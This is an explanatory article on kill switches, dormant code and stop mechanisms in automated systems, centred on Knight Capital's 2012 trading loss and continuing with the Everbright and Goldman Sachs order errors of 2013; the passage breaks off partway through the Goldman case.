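# Kill switches and dormant code in automated trading and control systems

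## How dormant code and stop mechanisms work

A kill switch is a function that stops an automated system, or one part of it, immediately and without first repairing the fault. Dormant code is code on a running system that does not run in ordinary use but that some input, setting or flag can still start. Both matter in one kind of accident, in which an old or unfinished function starts to run and acts many times a second while the people in charge have no quick way to halt it. The best-known example is Knight Capital, a US stock broker that lost over $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading in August 2012, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Accidents in spaceflight, radiotherapy, aviation, oil drilling and cloud computing have shared some of these features, but seldom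 all of them.

### Why speed matters

An automated system runs in a loop. It reads inputs (a price, a tank level, the position of a pilot's controls), applies rules to choose an action, carries the action out and starts again. For example, a broker's order router might receive a customer's order to buy 10,000 shares, called the parent order. The router checks how many shares each exchange has on offer and sends out smaller child orders, perhaps 300 shares to one exchange and 500 to another, until it has filled the parent. A faulty router repeats its mistake on every pass through the loop, whereas a clerk who misread the customer's instructions would spoil one trade and somebody would probably question it.

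Before Knight's accident, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gave the example of an algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If it malfunctions and nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million to the market. The loss would depend on how many of those orders traded and how prices then moved. The calculation leaves out the time needed to respond once someone notices the fault, so the total value of the orders could be higher. Each order is worth only $6,000, too little to attract attention on its own.

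### How code becomes dormant

Firms often retire a function but leave its code in place. Deleting code takes work and is risky, because another part of the program may still call it. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software*, a page of the agency's software handbook, tells engineers to check for this before they remove anything. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025), a study of programmers' comments about ageing code, has one category for code that programmers know is obsolete but have not removed, and another for code that nobody maintains and whose status is unclear. The researchers put unused code in the unclear category unless a comment explicitly called for its removal. They could not tell from the comments alone whether something elsewhere still depended on the code, and a maintainer reading the same comments years later would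 have much the same difficulty.

Reuse also produces dormant code. A company that builds a new product on an old one's software tends to take over whole modules, including functions the new product does not need. Keaton's *Proposed revision of “6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code”* (2010), a draft for an international working group on weaknesses in programming languages, lists unneeded library code and diagnostic routines among the legitimate reasons for idle code in a program.

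Other code is dormant because developers install it before it is needed. They control it with a flag, a stored or transmitted value that tells a program which of its functions to run. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) explains that a flag lets a team send unfinished and untested code to live servers as "latent code which may never be turned on". Hodgson thought that flags of this type should generally last no more than a week or two. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced every flag in the main flag files of two large open-source projects: Kubernetes, which manages programs across fleets of servers, and GitLab, a platform for storing and releasing code. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab. By August 2025, Kubernetes developers had added 603 flags and removed 448, while GitLab's had added 3,442 and removed 3,038.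 Tërnava calculated that additions exceeded removals by about 35% in Kubernetes and 13% in GitLab. The Kubernetes figure is probably too low, because sorting the list alphabetically was counted as removing flags and adding them again. A flag is not itself dormant code, but if a two-way flag stays at one setting for two years, the code behind the other setting goes unused for that time while the program around it changes.

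Some code is kept for emergencies. Keaton's examples include defensive code that runs only after a hardware failure, and Hodgson described switches that let operators turn off inessential features of a website under heavy load. A software kill switch is therefore usually dormant code too, and has the same drawback that hardly anybody has seen it run.

### What starts it

A flag is the most direct trigger for dormant code. The code can run when an operator sets the flag wrongly, or when developers give an old flag a new purpose but part of the system still uses the old meaning.

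A new input can activate dormant code without anyone changing a setting. A program may contain a branch for a type of message that no customer has ever sent, and the first such message runs code that has never run in live use. Partial installation can also activate dormant code and is harder to spot. Large services run the same program on many machines, and an update that reaches only most of them leaves two versions running at once. A message that has one meaning on the updated machines may then trigger a retired function on the rest.

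The remaining trigger is a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version of its code or settings. Operators use it early in an incident, usually with good reason. But a rollback restores everything in the earlier version, including functions the update had removed, while incoming messages may still be formatted for the new version.

In all of these cases, the change that triggers the accident can itself be correct. A test of the new function would pass because the fault is in something the testers had no reason to run.

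### Dead code and deactivated code

Aviation software standards distinguish dead code from deactivated code. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, dead code results from a development error, is not tied to any requirement, and cannot run in any configuration of the aircraft's computer, according to the definition quoted in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (2022). Deactivated code is included by design. The previous edition, DO-178B, as quoted by Keaton, applies the term to code that the designers never intend to run, such as part of an older component, and to code that runs only in certain configurations, such as when a particular hardware pin selects it. According to the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide the FAA, the US aviation regulator, wrote for its own engineers, DO-178C revised both definitions to clear up common mistakes and added the term "extraneous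 code".

The terms have different meanings outside aviation. In MISRA C, a set of rules for programming in C, dead code is code that runs but could be removed without changing what the program does. NASA treats "dead" and "dormant" as the same thing. The aviation sense is the useful one for accidents because it separates dead code, which cannot start, from dormant code, which can. Dead code in the aviation sense is mostly a nuisance, although Keaton noted that an intruder can make a program jump to it.

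Dead code and dormant code are hard to tell apart. Keaton's entry also covers code that developers believe is dead but that still runs, as when a program contains several functions with the same name and the language's rules select the forgotten one. *Dead Code Elimination*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, recommends having the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) remove unreachable code. This works for code that the compiler can show is unreachable, but the compiler will leave in a function behind a flag whose value is supplied while the program is running, because that function is reachable. There is also no general way to determine by inspection whether all of a program's code can be reached. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* explains that showing this generally takes tests of the whole system that execute every statement. Even a perfect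 result would not expose dormant code, which is reachable by definition, so somebody has to know that the function no longer has a purpose.

### Four kinds of stop

The mildest stop blocks a single action and lets the system keep running. A pre-trade control is a check that can block an order before it leaves the firm. The SEC's 2010 rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. An interlock is a device that physically or logically prevents a dangerous action unless a condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not heat with its door open. These checks are fast, but they stop only what their limits cover. A limit of $1 million per order would not have blocked any of the $6,000 orders in the SEC's example. Only a limit on the running total would have.

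A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a measured quantity, such as a price fall, passes a set limit. It works without anyone watching, provided that someone has chosen the right quantity to measure.

A person usually decides when to use a kill switch and can therefore respond to a fault that nobody foresaw, but this human judgement causes delay. Hodgson compared the long-lived switches on websites to a manually operated circuit breaker, and he insisted that operators must be able to use them without releasing new software. A kill switch may also fail if its command has to travel through the faulty program or its network.

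A physical cut-off avoids that dependence by removing power, fuel or the network connection. A familiar example is the red emergency-stop button on industrial machinery, which detailed international standards cover. Cut-offs also stop functions that should keep running.

Stop mechanisms can themselves fail. A pre-trade control that crashes either lets the firm's orders go out unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or blocks them all, which they call failing closed. A worse problem is a fault that goes unnoticed because the device is normally idle. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes the accident at Buncefield, a British oil depot. A failed level sensor kept the high-level alarm from sounding, and then the independent switch that should have shut off the flow into the tank also failed. The tank overflowed and there was an explosion. Proof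 tests guard against hidden faults by periodically checking whether a normally idle safety device would work when needed.

### Safe states

A stop should leave a system in a safe state, a condition in which the stop itself does no harm. This is easy to arrange on a factory press. Springs hold the brake on and only power can release it, so when the power is cut, by button or by accident, the ram stops where it is and the operator can take his hands out. An aircraft at 10,000 metres can't reach a safe state until it lands, and cutting its power leaves it high, fast and harder to control. A stop on an aircraft therefore has to be partial. The crew disconnects one automatic function, and something else, normally the crew, takes over the flying.

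Stopping a trading system is only partly safe. Halting a router's orders harms nobody in itself, but the firm may still own shares it never meant to buy, and their price keeps changing.

### Time to stop

These considerations fit into a rough formula:

harm ≈ (rate of harm × time to stop) + cost of what is left behind

Time to stop is the time from the first wrong action to the last. It has four parts: detecting that something is wrong, deciding to stop, acting on the decision, and waiting for the action to take effect. The rate of loss is an average over this time, since losses can speed up or slow down.

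In an invented example, a broker's router begins sending 50 wrong orders a second and loses $2 on each, or $6,000 a minute. Staff notice after four minutes. They spend ten minutes looking for the cause and asking who is allowed to halt trading, then two more finding and using the kill switch. The last orders stop a minute later. Selling the unwanted shares then costs $25,000, and compensating customers whose proper orders were delayed costs $5,000. The right-hand column shows the same fault with a circuit breaker that trips on an abnormal number of orders.

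| | Kill switch worked by staff | Automatic circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 4 min | 5 s |
| Deciding | 10 min | none |
| Acting | 2 min | none |
| Taking effect | 1 min | 5 s |
| Time to stop | 17 min | 10 s |
| Loss while running | $102,000 | $1,000 |
| Selling unwanted shares | $25,000 | about $250 |
| Compensating customers | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $132,000 | about $6,250 |

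A quicker button would barely help this firm. Cutting the time to act from two minutes to one would save $6,000 in running losses. A standing rule that the person on duty may stop trading without asking would save $54,000 if it cut the time to decide from ten minutes to one. The circuit breaker would save even more, but the firm incurs the $5,000 customer cost every time it trips, even when the alarm is false, and about 25 false alarms would cancel the savings. This cost is the main reason firms hesitate to use sensitive automatic stops, and it is a reasonable concern.

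The formula suits harm that accumulates steadily. In a chemical plant there may be no harm until a vessel bursts, so the stop has to come before then. Akintoye and Harrow, two process engineers, estimated the time available by dividing the margin between the alarm setting and the danger point by the rate at which the measurement is rising. One compressor in their study had an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C, which would allow ten minutes at an assumed rise of four degrees a minute. The industry guideline they cited recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. That figure is a design allowance, and some operators would be quicker, but the time available fell well short of it in all three scenarios they simulated. They concluded that an alarm that relies on a person to respond could not count as an effective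 safety layer.

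## Knight Capital, 2012: retired code and 45 minutes without a stop

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's router sent wrong orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The harm began with the first wrong order, whereas an operator in a chemical plant may have some minutes between an alarm and any harm.

Knight, based in Jersey City, was a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell shares throughout the day and earns the difference between its two prices. It had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2011 and made $187 million before tax, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* for 2012. The SEC estimated that Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The fault was in an order router called SMARS, which generally accounted for 1% of all such trading or a little more.

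Most of what the public knows about the accident comes from the SEC's order of October 2013, which settled its charges against Knight. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC wanted to establish which rules Knight had broken, so the order covers missing controls in detail but includes very little about what Knight's staff believed at the time.

### How the old code survived

SMARS once had a function called Power Peg. The SEC did not describe Power Peg's commercial purpose, but it filled parent orders much as any router does. Its cumulative quantity function counted the shares traded so far and signaled the program when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where other parts of the program could still call it.

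In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS sequence so that another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when it had filled an order. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and would ordinarily have had little reason to, since the firm had not used it for two years. The broken code stayed dormant in SMARS for seven years without causing harm.

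The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) then announced a Retail Liquidity Program to attract small investors with better prices. The SEC approved it on 3 July 2012, and it was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for the SMARS router so that its customers could take part. The code would run when a flag on an order was set to "yes", and the programmers reused the flag that had once started Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg in the same update. A "yes" would start the new code on an updated server but Power Peg on a server without the update.

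SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days, but a technician did not copy it to the eighth. No second technician checked the work. The SMARS group had no written procedures for installing code, although other groups at Knight did.

In its quarterly filing of 9 August, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight blamed software installed "that day". The SEC's dates are slightly different and more worrying, because they mean the omission could have gone unnoticed for several days. Probably nothing would have exposed it in that time, since orders carrying the flag had no reason to arrive before the scheme began. Installing software in stages is normally a precaution against bad new code, but here the new code was good, and watching the updated servers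 could not reveal the problem on the one that still had the old version.

### One parent order through the loop

The SEC described Power Peg in words and did not print the code, so what follows is a simplified reconstruction. With its counter in place, the loop would have looked something like this:

```
filled = 0
while filled < parent_quantity:
    executed = send_child_order(100)
    filled = filled + executed
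stop
```

After 2005 the count took place earlier in the sequence, outside the loop:

```
filled = count_executions()    # runs once, before any child order
while filled < parent_quantity:
    send_child_order(100)
stop                           # never reached
```

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and the router sends child orders for 100 shares each, every one of which fills immediately. In the first version, `filled` rises by 100 on every pass. It reaches 1,000 after the tenth child order, so the condition on the second line becomes false and the loop ends. In the second version, `filled` starts at zero and nothing inside the loop can change it. After the tenth child order completes the customer's purchase, the program still compares zero with 1,000, so it continues to send orders.

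| Child orders sent | Shares bought | `filled` with the counter | `filled` without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000, so the loop ends | 0 |
| 11 | 1,100 | | 0 |
| 18,900 | 1.9 million | | 0 |

The last row is roughly what happened to the average parent order at Knight. The firm's 212 faulty parent orders led to about 4 million executions, or nearly 18,900 each, averaging about 100 shares per execution. The customer got the 1,000 shares he had ordered, and the trades beyond that were Knight's own.

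Each of these child orders would have looked normal on its own. The fault was in the rule for when to stop sending them, which is why it could affect so many different stocks at Knight's expense. Before Knight had published any details, George Michaels, a former bank technologist looking at the case from outside, suggested in WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* that the program had failed to register completed trades and so kept trading. The SEC found that another part of Knight's order-handling system did register that the parent orders had been filled, but did not pass this on to SMARS.

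### The morning of 1 August

The first signs came before the market opened. Knight had also received orders for the early session, separate from the 212, and from about 8:01 an internal system sent automatic e-mails to a group of staff in response. The e-mails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by 9:30.

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. The SEC called them a potential opportunity to fix the fault before the open. How good an opportunity it was depends on how many such e-mails arrived on a normal morning, which the SEC did not report. If staff usually got hundreds, another 97 would hardly have stood out. The stronger criticism is that nobody used the messages after 9:30 either, when people were searching for a fault named in the e-mails.

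The market opened at 9:30, and flagged orders began to reach the eighth server. The SEC found that senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up at the open. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, New York Times) reports that NYSE's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes". *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (Slashdot, 2012) reproduces a Wall Street Journal passage in which unnamed sources put the call at about 9:35 and said Knight's traders and supervisors then had trouble finding which system was at fault. On these accounts, detection took about five minutes at most, and deciding and acting took nearly all the remaining time until the orders stopped.

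Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* cites two people briefed on the matter as saying that the team went through eight sets of software before it understood what had happened. During the search, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. More parent orders then started Power Peg on those servers, which had been working properly.

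The rollback made the problem worse, though it was reasonable to suspect the new function on its first day. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag triggered Power Peg on those seven servers too. If the orders were spread evenly across the servers, one flagged order in eight went wrong before the rollback and all of them did afterwards. To roll back safely, Knight would also have had to stop accepting orders with the flag set, or clear the flag as they came in.

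The SEC did not give the time of the rollback, so the rollback's share of the loss is unknown. Trading volume across all NYSE stocks, which the New York Times compared with the average of the previous seven days, gives a hint of the timing. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58 at about six times the usual level, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. The rise could have come from the fault spreading from one server to eight, or from new parent orders arriving steadily, each with its own endless loop.

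It is also unclear who stopped the orders. The SEC referred to the moment when Knight stopped sending them, while the Journal's sources said that NYSE had to call several times before deciding to "shut the firm off". Both accounts could be true, because SMARS sent child orders to more than one trading venue and an exchange can cut a firm off only from its own.

### Positions and losses

In 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, in 154 stocks and for more than 397 million shares. (The press release from the SEC (2013) describes the 4 million as orders, but the SEC's order against Knight describes them as executions.) Knight ended with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, all unwanted shares it had bought. In the other 74 it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

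Knight lost money because its own orders had moved the prices. A firm that has pushed a price up by buying will normally get less than it paid when it sells. The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. The eventual loss of about $460 million was roughly 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions, which is broadly consistent with price moves of this size.

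Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's positions at a discount, as Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported, so part of the loss came from selling quickly. NYSE reviewed 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six of them, according to The Trade, which left Knight with nearly all of its erroneous trades. Under the rule then in force, the exchange cancelled trades at least 30% away from the price at the start of trading, Bloomberg News reported. Regulators had tightened the rules on cancelling trades after the market crash of May 2010, because market makers had complained that they could not trade without knowing which trades would stand.

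Knight first announced a loss of $440 million, then reported $461.1 million, including related costs, in its third-quarter results (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

Hardly any of this money left the firm while the router ran. Knight built up positions at about $148 million a minute and took the losses when it disposed of them. An earlier stop would have kept those positions smaller.

### Controls that could not refuse an order

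Most of Knight's controls were upstream of SMARS. The systems that received, managed and internally matched customers' orders all checked for mistaken orders, and the 212 parent orders passed because they were correct. The error arose later, inside SMARS, and the SEC found no adequate check between SMARS and the market.

One control did apply to child orders, because it capped the limit price of their parent order. A buy order's limit could be no more than 9.5% above the best offer, and a sell order's no more than 9.5% below the best bid. This protected against orders at absurd prices, but it would not have caught a stream of orders at sensible prices. It also did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, including the 212.

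The SEC's example of a better control was to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. In the invented case above, this check would compare the child orders with the 1,000-share parent order and block the eleventh. Its designers would not need to know about Power Peg or predict what might go wrong.

Knight's financial limits also failed to stop the orders. The unwanted shares went into the 33 Account, an internal account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million position limit, but exceeding it triggered no automatic action, and Knight had no firm-wide limit that would have blocked orders. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff who saw it filling up could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

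Knight's staff were watching the 33 Account on PMON, a monitoring system that showed positions after trades had taken place. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It also did not display limits, so staff had to know that the account's limit was $2 million to tell that its positions, which were in the billions, exceeded it. When trading volume was high, PMON fell behind and its reports became inaccurate.

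The SEC noted in a footnote that Knight automatically stopped trading in certain strategies of one trading group when profits or losses passed set limits. Knight therefore already knew how to build a circuit breaker for strategies that were meant to take risks, but it had not put one on the router, which was only supposed to carry out instructions.

### What a binding limit would have done

Adding the long and short positions together gives $6.65 billion. Over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, this is about $2.5 million a second:

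$6,650 million ÷ 2,700 s ≈ $2.46 million per second

At that rate the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. Trading volumes on NYSE show that the rate was not constant, and the first minute was much quieter than average. But even at a hundredth of the average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about 81 seconds, before the exchange's first call.

A $2 million limit may have been too tight to use as an automatic stop. The account also held positions unrelated to the fault, and somebody will soon turn off a limit that trips on every busy day. The table therefore shows larger limits, assuming the same constant rate and 7% loss.

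| Limit on total positions | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 s | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 s | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 min 23 s | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 min 46 s | $69 million |
| None | 45 min | $460 million |

The losses in the upper rows are probably too high, since smaller trades would have moved prices less. But a real stop takes a moment to work, and each second of delay would have added about $2.5 million in positions. Orders already in the market may also still trade, and Knight's existing group limits did not count them. Still, a limit of $1 billion, far above anything the 33 Account was supposed to hold, would have prevented about 85% of the loss.

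### A warning in 2011

Knight had lost money in a similar way ten months earlier. It used test data in a disaster recovery exercise one weekend in October 2011. When trading began on Monday, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, changing it to stop quoting after it received an execution, and adding a check of the test data to a disaster-recovery checklist. The second change was a real stop mechanism of the kind that SMARS lacked. But the SEC found that Knight did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. The two accidents had different causes, so a firm that looked only at causes would have had no reason to connect them. In both, however, an automated system kept sending orders that Knight did not intend,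 and no control blocked them before they reached the market.

Knight's formal reviews had the same gap. In 2011 its compliance department assessed the firm against the SEC's 2010 market access rule, which covers brokers' controls. The staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied, but this method could not identify missing controls. The assessment did not consider a malfunction in SMARS or the fact that PMON could not block an order, and later reviews did not consider installation procedures or unused code. Reviewers spent some of their time correcting the description of the controls, which still omitted important systems into the summer of 2012. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said in the SEC's press release that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would then limit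 the harm.

### Was it one technician's slip?

People remember that a technician failed to copy the code to one of Knight's eight servers. Henrico Dolfing (2019), a consultant who wrote a case study of the accident, called this "a simple human error". *Preventing Crashes*, by Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, similarly describes a small error that nearly bankrupted the firm. These descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The accident would not have happened if the technician had copied the code to all eight servers, and the SEC said that a simple double-check could have averted it.

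The damage that morning depended on more than the technician's slip. If the counter had still been in place, the eighth server would have filled each flagged order once, by an obsolete method, and stopped, and a few customers might have got a worse price. If Knight had used a new flag instead of reusing the old one, the eighth server would presumably have ignored or rejected the orders because it had no function to match the flag. The slip also doesn't explain the rollback, in which staff removed the new code from the seven servers where the technician had installed it correctly, leaving all eight running Power Peg.

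The SEC's press release named two "critical technology missteps": the move of the counter in 2005 and the faulty installation in 2012. The list is incomplete because it omits the reused flag.

Any firm should also expect to miss one server in eight occasionally. If a careful technician overlooks one server in a hundred, an update to eight servers has a nearly 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of missing at least one. Having a colleague who catches nine omissions in ten check the work would reduce this to below 1%. That check is worthwhile, but a firm that updates its router every month would still expect to miss a server about once in eleven years, so the system has to be designed to survive an omission.

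Psychologists have studied why a slip like this attracts so much attention. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim asked people to think about accidents and propose remedies. Many participants who had first thought of an "if only" then chose a remedy aimed at human behaviour, even in a setting where such remedies otherwise had little appeal. The researchers' explanation was that "if only" thoughts tend to focus on something a person did, and this focus carries over into the choice of remedy.

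John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, made a related criticism of the SEC. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), he argued that the SEC's order should not serve as an account of the accident. The order compares what Knight did with what the rules required, and saying that somebody should have checked the server does not explain why nobody did. People generally do what makes sense to them at the time, given their goals and what they can see. Allspaw pointed out that aviation has a separate body to investigate accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board, whereas electronic trading had only its regulator. He also thought the size of a loss distorts judgement, and asked whether readers would think Knight's precautions so poor if it had lost $1,000.

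Allspaw is right that the order leaves the most interesting questions open. Nobody outside Knight knows why its programmers left Power Peg in place, why they reused the flag or what staff expected when they removed the new code. There may have been good reasons, since deleting old code carries its own risks and message formats often have little room for new flags. His argument does less to undermine the order's sequence of events, which fits what Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal had reported from their own sources in August 2012. Some "if only" claims also blame nobody and hold whatever the staff were thinking. For example, a check at the exit would have blocked the eleventh child order.

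### Was there no kill switch?

Within days of the accident, traders were asking why Knight had not turned the system off. Several told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that trading firms typically have a command that halts everything immediately. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, said he would have been surprised if the problem had lasted even a minute or two. Advanced Trading's *Was Knight's Disaster Caused By Lack of an Off Switch?* discussed the possibility that Knight had no such command, with the proviso "if this is true".

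The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to halt SMARS, its order router, in response to the router's own abnormal behaviour, and that the firm needed to give its technology staff "clear guidance" about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It did not find that Knight had no way to stop the router. The need for guidance makes sense only if staff could disconnect a system. They could install and remove software on the servers during the incident, and people with that much access can usually stop a program or unplug a machine. The order does not establish whether Knight had a single button to disconnect the router, or how long disconnecting it would have taken.

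On this evidence, staff lacked a reason to stop before they understood the fault. They could not see which system was responsible, because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources and the team had eight sets of software to search. SMARS handled perhaps a tenth of Knight's trading, so halting it alone would have been a fairly modest step. But until they found the source, the sure way to stop the orders was to stop the whole firm, which handled about a tenth of US stock trading.

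Stopping would have been a serious step. In Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012), Bernard Donefer, a professor of information systems, explained that market makers have to stay in the market unless there is a major error, while other fast traders can stop whenever they feel uneasy. Knight's situation surely counted as a major error, but somebody had to decide that it did.

Stopping would still have cost little compared with the loss. Knight's 2011 revenue averaged about $5.6 million per trading day, so closing the entire firm for a day would have cost roughly as much as 33 seconds of the faulty trading. This comparison leaves out customers who might have gone elsewhere, though many left anyway. It also relies on the total loss, which nobody knew at 9:35 because the screen showing Knight's positions lagged and the loss depended on prices Knight had yet to get.

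People who stop a system early can also face criticism. Allspaw (2019) compared Knight, which critics blamed for waiting, with NYSE, which deliberately halted its own trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. He and three colleagues praised the halt as a "sacrifice decision", one that accepts a sure loss to avoid a possibly larger one. The New York Times declined their article and ran one that called the exchange bumbling and irrelevant. An employee who expects such criticism will want to be sure before halting anything, and at Knight becoming sure took most of 45 minutes. A standing rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have removed the need for that judgement.

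### Rescue, merger and penalty

Knight's shares closed at $10.33 the day before the accident. They fell 32% on Wednesday and another 63% on Thursday, to $2.58, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Customers and trading partners lost confidence, and Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged in a shareholder notice that the resulting cash shortage would have threatened its ability to continue if it had not acted at once.

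On 6 August six financial firms, including Jefferies, Blackstone and the trading company GETCO, invested $400 million in Knight. In return they received preferred shares that they could convert into common stock at $1.50 a share (Knight Capital Group, 2012). This amounted to about 267 million new shares and gave the investors most of the company. Knight merged with GETCO on 1 July 2013.

In October 2013 the SEC censured Knight and fined it $12 million, about as much as Knight had lost in 70 seconds. It was the agency's first case under the market access rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to note the details because the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. The firm highlighted charges that went beyond financial limits: Knight had not ensured that new code was installed in an orderly way, had not retested old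 code left on its servers, and had no controls to halt a system behaving abnormally. The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, how it responded to incidents, and whether its limits could block an order.

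## Everbright, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup: trading errors that passed existing controls

Knight's position limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. In three later trading errors, the firms had controls that could reject or hold orders, but bad orders still reached the market. Everbright Securities in Shanghai checked its orders against a price of zero, staff at Goldman Sachs lifted the automatic blocks, and a Citigroup trader in London dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

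Only the Everbright case involves little-used code. Goldman's error came from a new configuration and Citigroup's from a number typed in the wrong box, so removing old functions would not have prevented either error.

### Everbright Securities, 16 August 2013

An Everbright trading desk used the firm's own money to trade exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a set basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. When a fund's price drifted from the value of its basket, the desk bought the cheaper of the two and sold the more expensive one. For one fund, this meant buying up to 180 Shanghai stocks at once, and sometimes a few of those orders failed. The system had a resubmit function to order the missing stocks again.

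The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) found that a programming mistake made that function call the routine for buying a whole basket instead of the one for buying single stocks. Traders had hardly used the function, and the system had gone live only a few weeks earlier, so ordinary trading had not exposed the mistake. On the morning of 16 August a trader used the function to complete a basket. In the two seconds from 11:05:08, the system generated 26,082 unintended orders worth 23.4 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion). Orders worth 7.27 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) were executed, and Shanghai's main share index jumped by more than 5%.

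Knight's Power Peg had once worked and broke while it was unused, whereas Everbright's function was probably faulty from the start. A single test with a partly filled basket should have exposed the fault.

A second program sent the orders to the exchange, and it did compare their value with the funds the desk was allowed to spend. But these were market orders, which buy at whatever price is available and so carry no price of their own. The program filled the gap with a zero:

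100,000 shares × 0 yuan = 0 yuan

This calculation gave an order of any size a cost of zero, which fell within any limit. The check ran as programmed, but it could never have refused a market order for lack of funds.

Nobody could have intervened within two seconds. Staff cancelled orders and shut the system down after the traders noticed abnormal totals and the exchange telephoned, but Everbright already owned the shares. At that day's closing prices, it had lost about 194 million yuan ($32 million).

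Everbright then made things worse for itself by trading before it disclosed the error. Chinese rules did not allow it to sell the shares on the day it bought them, so it reduced its risk by selling stock-index futures, a position that would gain if the market fell. It also converted some of the shares into ETF units, which it could sell at once. Trading resumed after lunch at 13:00, and Everbright disclosed the error at 14:22. Between those times, it sold 6,240 futures contracts and the ETF units to buyers who did not know that the morning's jump was a mistake.

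The CSRC treated this as insider trading. It calculated that Everbright had gained, or avoided losing, about 87 million yuan, confiscated that sum and fined the company five times as much. The total of 523 million yuan was about 2.7 times the trading loss. The regulator also barred four senior people from the securities markets for life. One of them, Yang Jianbo, who ran the trading department, went to court and argued that hedging was the normal response to an unwanted position, but he lost.

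Yang had a point, since a firm that has bought $1.2 billion of shares by mistake should reduce its risk. The objection is that Everbright sold before it announced the error. If it had announced the error first, prices would probably have dropped before it could sell, and it would have borne the loss that it instead passed to the buyers. Stopping the orders still left Everbright with a position, and disposing of that position cost more than the error had.

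### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

Four days later, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced orders to US options exchanges in less than an hour. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, and one US contract normally covers 100 shares.

Goldman ran an engine that matched customers' orders against the firm's own "axes", indications of what Goldman might be willing to trade. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a summary of the regulator's order, explains that an axe was supposed to stay inside the engine until a customer's order matched it. Goldman had just installed new matching software. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error turned the axes into live orders, all priced at $1. The National Law Review (2015) quotes the finding that the employee who set up the configuration did not "fully understand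 the technical operation" of the new order flow. Nobody adequately reviewed his work before it went live.

Selling an option for $1 is harmless if it is worth about $1, but many options are worth far more. If Goldman sold an option worth $5 a share for $1, it would lose $4 a share, or $400 on each contract.

These orders had to pass two sets of controls to reach the exchanges. One was a price check, whose limits Goldman had set much wider before the market opened than during regular hours. The SEC called the early limits unreasonably wide, although a firm has some reason to widen them when there are few fresh prices to compare an order with. It found that limits like those of regular hours would have intercepted thousands of the $1 orders.

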